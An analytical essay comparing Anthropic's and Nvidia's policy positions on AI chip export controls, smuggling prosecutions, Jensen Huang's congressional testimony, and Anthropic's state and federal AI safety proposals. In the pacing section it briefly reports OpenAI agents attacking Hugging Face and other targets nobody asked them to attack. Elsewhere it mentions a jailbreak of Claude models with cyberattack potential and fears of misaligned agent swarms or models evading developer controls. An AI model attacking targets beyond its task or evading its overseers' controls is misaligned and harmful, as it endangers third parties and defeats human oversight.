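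That comparison is overblown, since most buyers of AI chips use them for civilian work. A better reason to doubt that sales give the US much influence is that the chips a Chinese company already has would keep working if Washington stopped the next shipment. The threat to stop it still gives Washington some leverage over a company that depends on Nvidia.

Anthropic doesn't object to spreading American AI in general. In his Senate testimony, Chhabra (2025) described two contests, one to build the best models and another to shape the AI systems that the rest of the world uses. Huang says America should get the most advanced chips first and have more of them than any other country. The two companies therefore share more aims than their quarrel suggests, but they disagree about whether China should be a customer.

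Anthropic replies that Huawei can't make enough chips to fill the gap. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's May 2026 paper cites an analysis putting Huawei's total computing output at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. With so little capacity, Huawei can sell everything it makes whether or not Nvidia competes with it. But guaranteed customers help Huawei finance new factories and better designs, so Huang's argument gets stronger the longer the controls last.

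Nvidia's trouble selling the H200 in China counts against Huang's argument. The US licensed the sales, but EconoTimes reports that Chinese restrictions left Nvidia unable to sell all the H200 products the licenses covered. Nvidia took a $0.4 billion charge related to the chip in the first half of its fiscal year. China is now protecting Huawei's market itself, and lifting American controls can't undo that. Huang could fairly answer that the earlier controls led China to avoid relying on American suppliers, but if so, the damage he warns of has largely happened already.

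### Smuggling cases since 2025

Prosecutors have since brought much larger smuggling cases than any Anthropic could cite in April 2025. In March 2026, the US charged three people at Super Micro Computer, an American server maker, with conspiring to send servers containing restricted chips to China. Choudhury (2026), in *Inside the $2.5B AI Heist*, values the servers at $2.5 billion or more and says the group allegedly used fake equipment to deceive an American inspector. In October, federal authorities arrested the owner of a California technology company accused of smuggling more than $300 million of servers with Nvidia components to China (Law360, *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*).

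Anthropic's price for an H100 gives a rough upper limit on the number of chips in each case:

| Case | Reported or alleged value | H100s the money would buy |
|---|---|---|
| South Korean company, 2020–2023 | $12 million | 510 |
| California, October 2026 | $300 million | 12,800 |
| Singapore, March 2025 | $390 million | 16,600 |
| Super Micro, March 2026 | $2.5 billion | 106,000 |

The true numbers would be lower, because a server contains much more than its AI chips and some of these servers may have held newer, more expensive chips. But even half of 106,000 H100s would equal DeepSeek's whole reported fleet in early 2025. Those chips could do as much pretraining as roughly 350,000 of the H20s that China bought legally in 2024, because the H20 is much slower at arithmetic.

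In November 2026 the Department of Justice (2026) said that under the Trump administration it had charged 17 defendants in six investigations into the smuggling of "billions of dollars' worth of semiconductors". EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes companies that appeared legitimate, transit points in Southeast Asia and relabeled goods. These routes look nothing like the ones in Anthropic's anecdotes, but they are close to the problem of shell companies that Anthropic raised in the same comment. EconoTimes also reports that the Commerce Department will require licenses for shipments of advanced chips to five countries, with an exception for firms headquartered in the US. That brings back a small part of what the Diffusion Rule would have done.

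The new cases also pose a problem for Amodei's position. In January 2025 he argued that smugglers could hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide $10 billion. The Super Micro case falls between those figures, and investigators eventually found it. Nobody knows how much smuggling they have missed. If the total is well above $10 billion, controls alone limit China's computing power less than he assumed, and enforcement becomes the more urgent problem.

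### Megaspeed and Huang's testimony

The case that brought Huang before Congress concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that bought Nvidia chips. The Department of Justice gives this timeline:

- In 2024 the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed for possible export control violations.
- In May 2025 its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to the company.
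- In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents inspected the company with Singaporean police.
- The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation, which is still open.

CBS News' *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips* (2026) recounts that Huang had until recently been certain that nobody was diverting Nvidia's chips to China. He gave up that position in early December 2026. Two House committees interviewed him for 11 hours on December 1, and Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on one of them, said afterward that Huang had admitted under oath that some chips had reached China. Two days later Huang told the Senate Banking Committee in public: "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). His admission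 is better evidence of smuggling than anything Anthropic has published, because it went against his own interests.

Huang did not admit that Nvidia had broken the law. In his written statement, he said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was sending them on to China or would do so later, and that he had not believed Megaspeed was doing so. When Elizabeth Warren accused him of lying about diversion, he replied that he had stated his honest belief.

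Under the Export Administration Regulations, which BIS enforces, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, and officials can infer it when a company willfully avoids the facts. Belief may therefore not settle the legal question, and it matters what Nvidia checked. According to the Republican majority's summary of the House interview, reported in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026), Huang didn't know or couldn't recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, what checks it had made or why it had stopped selling. At the Senate hearing, however, he said Nvidia stopped because it had inspected Megaspeed's data centers and come away thinking that Megaspeed wanted to hide some of the equipment.

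Lawmakers also asked about Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive, who is not related to Jensen Huang. US officials reportedly suspect her of links to Chinese intelligence. She and Jensen Huang also reportedly had an undisclosed personal relationship, which could have been a conflict of interest because Megaspeed was an Nvidia customer. He denies giving her confidential information and says the government never warned him about her.

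Nvidia's best defense is that the government didn't formally warn it about Megaspeed. BIS can require a company to get a license to ship to a particular customer by sending it an "is informed" letter. Nvidia says it received no such letter, that Megaspeed wasn't on the trade blacklist, and that it stopped selling voluntarily. The request for its sales records a month earlier was at least a strong hint. Still, if Commerce suspected Megaspeed in 2024 and let sales continue until mid-2025, much of the blame belongs to the government. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate committee, has asked Commerce for a list of all "is informed" letters since January 2025.

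Nvidia has since created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence, along with a board committee on export controls. It has also developed Fleet Intelligence, which helps it locate its chips. EconoTimes reports that an expanded program will use it with cloud companies outside the US and cover more than 100,000 GPUs. This resembles the tracking that the Chip Security Act would require, except that Nvidia can set the scope itself.

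### Lobbying and new AI laws

Nvidia has lobbied hard to keep its Chinese market open. According to CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* (2026), its general counsel, Tim Teter, helped direct a campaign of nearly $10.5 million through the Semiconductor Industry Association, where he is a longtime board member. CBS's sources said he spoke with government officials, including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, several times a day. Huang valued China's AI market at $50 billion, about 5,000 times the cost of the campaign.

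Huang objects to other AI rules as well. At Salesforce's Dreamforce conference in San Francisco on September 15, 2026, he said, "We don't need any new laws. We don't need new regulations." Amodei had argued for slowing AI development earlier in the same keynote (Stanciuc, 2026, *"We don't need any new laws," Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce*). Huang's position is consistent in that he resists government limits on both chips and models. By December his tone had changed, and he told senators that the government sets policy and Nvidia's job is to comply fully.

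### The dispute over open-weight models

In July 2026 the two men clashed over open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights so that anyone can download, run and modify them. Many of the best are Chinese. After reports that US officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models, Huang and dozens of technology companies signed an open letter in support of open weights. Some people accused Anthropic of wanting a ban to protect its business.

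Amodei responded on July 27 in *Our position on open-weights models* (2026) that "Anthropic has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", and he called models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He thinks powerful open models carry extra risk because their developers can't monitor how people use them or withdraw them after release. But he argued that a ban that applied to American businesses wouldn't stop criminals, or a Chinese government that keeps its most powerful model secret. He acknowledged that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, "but that has never been my goal". He also rejected the letter's claim that open weights necessarily make AI safer, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

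The denial fits what Anthropic had asked for until then. In its 2025 comment to the Commerce Department, Anthropic proposed export restrictions on some model weights, which is different from banning Americans from using open models. But Amodei's alternatives to a ban included tighter chip controls and action against distillation, both of which would make it harder for Chinese labs to build competitive open models. American companies could still use whatever those labs released, but Anthropic would face weaker competition from it.

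### What each company stands to gain

Nvidia has a clear interest in opposing export controls, because every restriction removes customers. It also benefits from open-weight models, Olson (2026) argues in *Nvidia's shocking U-turn is bad news for Anthropic*, since many competing AI developers make a bigger market for chips than a few dominant ones. Anthropic needs customers to believe that Claude is worth paying much more for, which gets harder as cheap Chinese models improve. Investors who spoke to Olson thought the effect on Anthropic might be modest, because better Chinese models would mainly compete for mid-level work while drug companies, banks and militaries would keep paying for the best.

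Quarreling with Nvidia is risky for Anthropic. It runs much of its work on Nvidia's chips, and a supplier with more orders than chips can choose whom to serve first. Anthropic's 2025 comment cites an account of Elon Musk begging Huang for more GPUs over dinner. Nvidia is also an investor. In November 2025, Microsoft, Nvidia and Anthropic announced that Nvidia would invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, which committed to buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft's cloud, running on Nvidia hardware. Amodei made his remark about North Korea two months after that announcement.

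Anthropic can bear that risk better than most AI companies because it also uses chips from Google and Amazon, and Nvidia has little reason to withhold chips from a company it partly owns. Even so, Amodei could have avoided the risk by saying nothing about the H200. Speaking might still have made sense on purely commercial grounds if weaker Chinese rivals were worth more to Anthropic than Nvidia's goodwill, but it would have been a strange risk to take two months after the deal.

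## Whether Anthropic asks for less on safety at home

A company's request for a rule is stronger if it is specific enough for legislators to write into law, if the rule would be binding, and if the company wants it urgently. It is also stronger if the rule would burden the company itself or if the company has given something up to get it, because a company can easily demand a rule that only hurts its competitors.

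### State laws and transparency

Anthropic's first big test on safety law was SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to write and follow safety plans. In July 2024 Anthropic wrote that it would support the bill only if legislators amended it. It wanted California to hold companies liable for catastrophes they caused, instead of enforcing safety standards before any harm happened. Legislators made many of the changes. In August Amodei told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but that Anthropic wasn't certain of this. Newsom vetoed the bill. Anthropic was more supportive than OpenAI, which had opposed the bill, but its endorsement was lukewarm and came after legislators had weakened the bill partly at its request.

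In July 2025 Anthropic proposed a federal transparency law that would require the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and summaries of their tests, and would make it illegal to lie about compliance. California's SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed that September and Newsom signed, is similar. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, Amodei says Anthropic also helped pass New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315. These state laws are binding, but they mainly require disclosure, and Anthropic already published most of what its own proposal would have required.

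The company took more risks to keep states free to regulate. In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to bar states from regulating AI for ten years without setting any federal rules. Amodei opposed the ban in the New York Times, and the Senate removed it 99 to 1. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who favor AI safeguards. That is about twice the cost of Nvidia's lobbying campaign for chip sales. The group also supports chip export controls, so the gift served both causes. Curi notes that Anthropic also disagreed with OpenAI and Google over a state safety bill.

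### The June proposal and the order against Claude

By June 2026 Amodei thought transparency was no longer enough. He compared advanced AI models to airplanes, which the Federal Aviation Administration must certify before they can carry passengers. Under his proposal, an independent evaluator would have to test every model above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that posed "unacceptable risks". The company also asked Congress not to block state AI laws unless it passed a "rigorous" federal one, according to *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws*, a Reuters story in the Miami Herald.

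That same month the government did block two of Anthropic's models, using export law. On June 12 Anthropic disabled Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone after the government ordered it to cut off all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, traces the order to an Amazon researcher who had found a way around the model's safeguards (a jailbreak) that might help people carry out cyberattacks. Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and that other companies' models shared them. Two weeks later Commerce let selected companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again. Rasser (2026) reports in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days.

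The government published neither the order nor its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) says the order was most likely an "is informed" letter, a private notice of the kind Nvidia says it never received about Megaspeed. Commerce often uses such letters to control chip exports, but Just Security calls the breadth of this order unprecedented.

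Anthropic objected to the method, but said the government should "have the ability to block unsafe deployments" through a clear process set out in statute. That position is consistent with its June proposal. It is less consistent with Anthropic's response in April 2025, when the company applauded H20 restrictions that Commerce had imposed through private letters to chipmakers. Anthropic could answer that those restrictions applied to sales to a few countries, while the June order covered nearly everyone in the world. Still, it objected to the use of private letters only after receiving one itself.

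### Pacing and antitrust

On September 12 Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), writing that AI companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He gave two reasons. AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face and other targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed three steps:

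1. Each leading AI company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. The second is legally risky, because competitors who agree to hold back their products can violate antitrust law even if they do it for safety. Amodei therefore asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption a ruse. The request is weak as policy, since a waiver would allow companies to slow down without requiring them to. It would also protect Anthropic from lawsuits. But the slowdown itself could cost the company a lot, and rival labs probably couldn't agree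 on one without some legal protection.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) grants that Amodei may be sincere but points out that Anthropic is winning the race Amodei wants to slow. If every lab slows down equally, the leader stays ahead. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk still endorsed the proposal within hours. According to Grech (2026) in *Dario Is Right*, President Trump rejected it and called the premise a "sick conspiracy".

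### The draft federal bill

On October 16 Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarizes its main provisions. The government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to involve a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and AI companies could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of this kind would have 72 hours to report it.

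According to *Anthropic wrote its own AI safety bill*, a cybersecurity newsletter (BagheeraAltered, 2026), the bill left the decision to halt a model to a federal judge, not an agency. It would also have overridden some state laws on disclosure and incident reporting.

Anthropic said the draft represented the proposals it had been advocating since June, but it was weaker on several points:

| | June proposal | October draft |
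|---|---|---|
| Grounds for blocking a model | "Unacceptable risks" | A foreseeable, imminent risk above the damage or casualty threshold |
| Areas of risk | Four, including automated AI research | Three, without automated AI research |
| Private evaluators | Government authorizes and inspects them | They register with Commerce |

The word "imminent" weakens the draft most. Suppose evaluators found a 5% chance that a model would help someone kill 10,000 people within two years. The expected toll would be 500 deaths, ten times the bill's threshold, but the company's lawyers could argue that the harm was not imminent. The draft would also require the government to prove that a model was dangerous, whereas an airplane maker has to satisfy the FAA that a design is safe before it can sell the plane.

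Hashim (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, and that it arguably made a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is today. The June order supports his view. Commerce halted two models with a letter. Under the draft, it would have struggled to persuade a judge that a jailbreak Anthropic called minor was about to cause $1 billion in damage. But the order also gives Anthropic a respectable reason to want a judge involved, because a government that can halt any model by private letter can use that power to punish a company it dislikes. The Pentagon had already designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February.

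Zvi Mowshowitz gave the draft's contents a more mixed review in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026). He judged it stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others, but not clearly better than passing no law, because it would have overridden so much state law.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft didn't include everything the company wanted, partly because Amodei's ideas on pacing were too new to put into legislative language. Mowshowitz (2026) objected in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that a company that circulates a bill is showing Congress what it would settle for. According to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, Anthropic promised to rewrite the language on state laws, which it called "not precise enough". That would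 fix one of the main complaints, but it wouldn't fix the standard for blocking a model.

Six weeks later, Amodei took a stronger position in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as saying that a federal law should primarily be "a floor rather than a ceiling", and that complying with it shouldn't shield companies from liability. Amodei's essay also shows the unevenness that critics complain about, because he asks Congress to pass three chip bills whose text already exists but offers what he calls an early outline of a safety law.

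### The requests compared

| Request | Specific | Binding | Urgent | Who bears most of the cost | What Anthropic gave up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the Diffusion Rule, 2025 | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Chipmakers and foreign buyers | Little |
| Three chip bills, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nvidia, toolmakers, Chinese buyers | Trade association membership, some of Nvidia's goodwill |
| SB 1047, 2024 | Yes | Yes, after amendments that weakened it | No | AI developers, including Anthropic | Little |
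| Transparency laws, 2025–26 | Yes | Yes, on disclosure | Somewhat | AI developers, including Anthropic | $20 million, allies in the industry |
| Draft federal bill, October 2026 | Yes | Yes, with a high bar for blocking a model | Yes | AI developers, including Anthropic | Little |
| Five principles, November 2026 | No | Yes, if enacted | Yes | AI developers, including Anthropic | Some speed |

The chip requests do better on the first three tests, and the 2026 bills clearly do. Critics are right that Anthropic has asked for more forceful rules on chips. But the domestic requests do better on the fourth test, because Anthropic would have to follow those rules itself, while chip controls mostly burden other companies.

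### Whether risk explains the difference

Hashim thought the October draft read like Anthropic's business interests winning out over its safety concerns. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, goes further and calls existential risk the company's marketing department. Combined with the record on chips, their criticism amounts to this argument:

1. Anthropic's requests on chips are strong.
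2. Its requests on safety at home are weaker.
3. Its leaders' own estimates of catastrophe would justify equally strong requests at home.
4. Therefore something other than risk, probably commercial interest, explains the difference.

The estimates in the third premise are high. At an Axios event in September 2025, Amodei put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, put the risk that AI kills everyone within ten years at above 10%, after a colleague, Jacob Coxon, resigned with a similar warning. Hubinger considered current models low-risk, but that makes the draft's standard look worse, because if most of the danger lies in later models and builds up gradually, it may not look imminent until very late. In his September essay, Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a swarm of misaligned agents could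 take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That is hundreds of times the draft's threshold, but officials in September 2026 could hardly have called it imminent.

The conclusion is weak because two requests can differ in strength for reasons other than risk or money, such as politics. Export controls rest on an existing statute, and the three chip bills cleared the House Foreign Affairs Committee with support from both parties. AI safety has no comparable federal law, and the president has called the case for pacing a conspiracy. A company that wants results might reasonably push hardest where it can win. But Anthropic kept asking for chip controls after the administration had dropped the Diffusion Rule and allowed H200 sales, so it doesn't ask only for what is popular. Politics also can't explain why Anthropic's draft was weaker in important respects than the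 FRONTIER Act, which already had sponsors from both parties.

Amodei's explanation is that safety science was too young. In his June essay, he says that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take or how to test for them, so detailed laws might have created paperwork while missing the real dangers. Lawfare drew on his January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, to urge legislators to match his humility about a technology that changes quickly. Amodei's explanation is the best defense of Anthropic's record up to early 2026, because officials can't test for a danger until someone knows how to measure it, whereas they can count chips without knowing what a future model will do.

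Even so, Amodei asked for binding chip controls in January 2025 based on a forecast about 2026 and 2027, and the same forecast led him to ask only for transparency at home. The defense also stopped applying in June 2026, when he wrote that the risks were "clearly here" and called for binding regulation, so it does not cover the October draft, which came four months later.

Anthropic has also made sacrifices for some of its positions. It has quarreled with the rest of the industry over state laws and taken a political side in an election year. Amodei says the company has often given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead to stay true to its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that it sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the short run, but says that at other times it doesn't. These sacrifices make it hard to believe that Anthropic's interest in safety law is only for show,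 but they don't explain why it would circulate a weak bill.

### What a lead over China is for

Amodei's main reply is that chip controls are themselves a safety policy. In *The Adolescence of Technology* he wrote that denying chips to autocracies for a few years would give democracies a "buffer" in which to build powerful AI more carefully. He argued that China was several years behind in producing advanced chips in quantity, and that there was "no reason to give a giant boost to their AI industry" in the meantime (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026). On this view, Anthropic asks for chip controls for the sake of safety, because labs with a competitor close behind won't slow down.

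A buffer only helps if the labs use it to slow down, though, and it may be small. By Chhabra's estimate, the American lead was six to nine months in July 2026. If Chinese labs kept going at full speed while American labs slowed to half speed, China would catch up in 12 to 18 months, and the Americans would then be six to nine months behind where they would otherwise have been. However they spread out the slowdown, American labs can't delay by more than their lead without falling behind China. Amodei hoped for "an extra year or two". He could get more time if China also slowed, either through an agreement or because its labs depend on copying American models, which would arrive more slowly.

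Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks even two years would be far too little. He thinks making the risk very small requires many years of slowdown, which the United States can't get without an agreement with China. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and negotiate. If China refused a deal, he would proceed as slowly as possible without losing to China, and try to slow China down. He therefore sees some value in a lead, but doesn't think it can replace an international agreement.

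Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, questions the assumption that the United States would still control AI powerful enough to outweigh industry, energy and alliances. If it might not, keeping chips from China removes only one of the dangers, and Anthropic's argument also needs strong safety rules at home.

Amodei is also ambiguous about whether he wants to give up any of the lead. In the September essay, he says coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". But American labs can slow down and keep their whole lead only if China slows too or chip controls hold it back further.

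Some signs suggest that Anthropic has begun to slow itself. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that on November 30 Amodei disclosed a training delay. *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic is already running a 14-day version of the proposed speed limit on self-improving AI internally. Two weeks is a small part of a six-to-nine-month lead, but the delays could add up if the limit applies repeatedly.

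If Anthropic slows down and OpenAI or Google doesn't, the American frontier keeps moving at nearly the same speed and Anthropic loses customers. Only a law or an agreement among the labs would make all of them use the time that chip controls are supposed to provide. By Amodei's own argument, the domestic rules should be at least as strong as the chip controls, but Congress is much closer to passing the chip controls.
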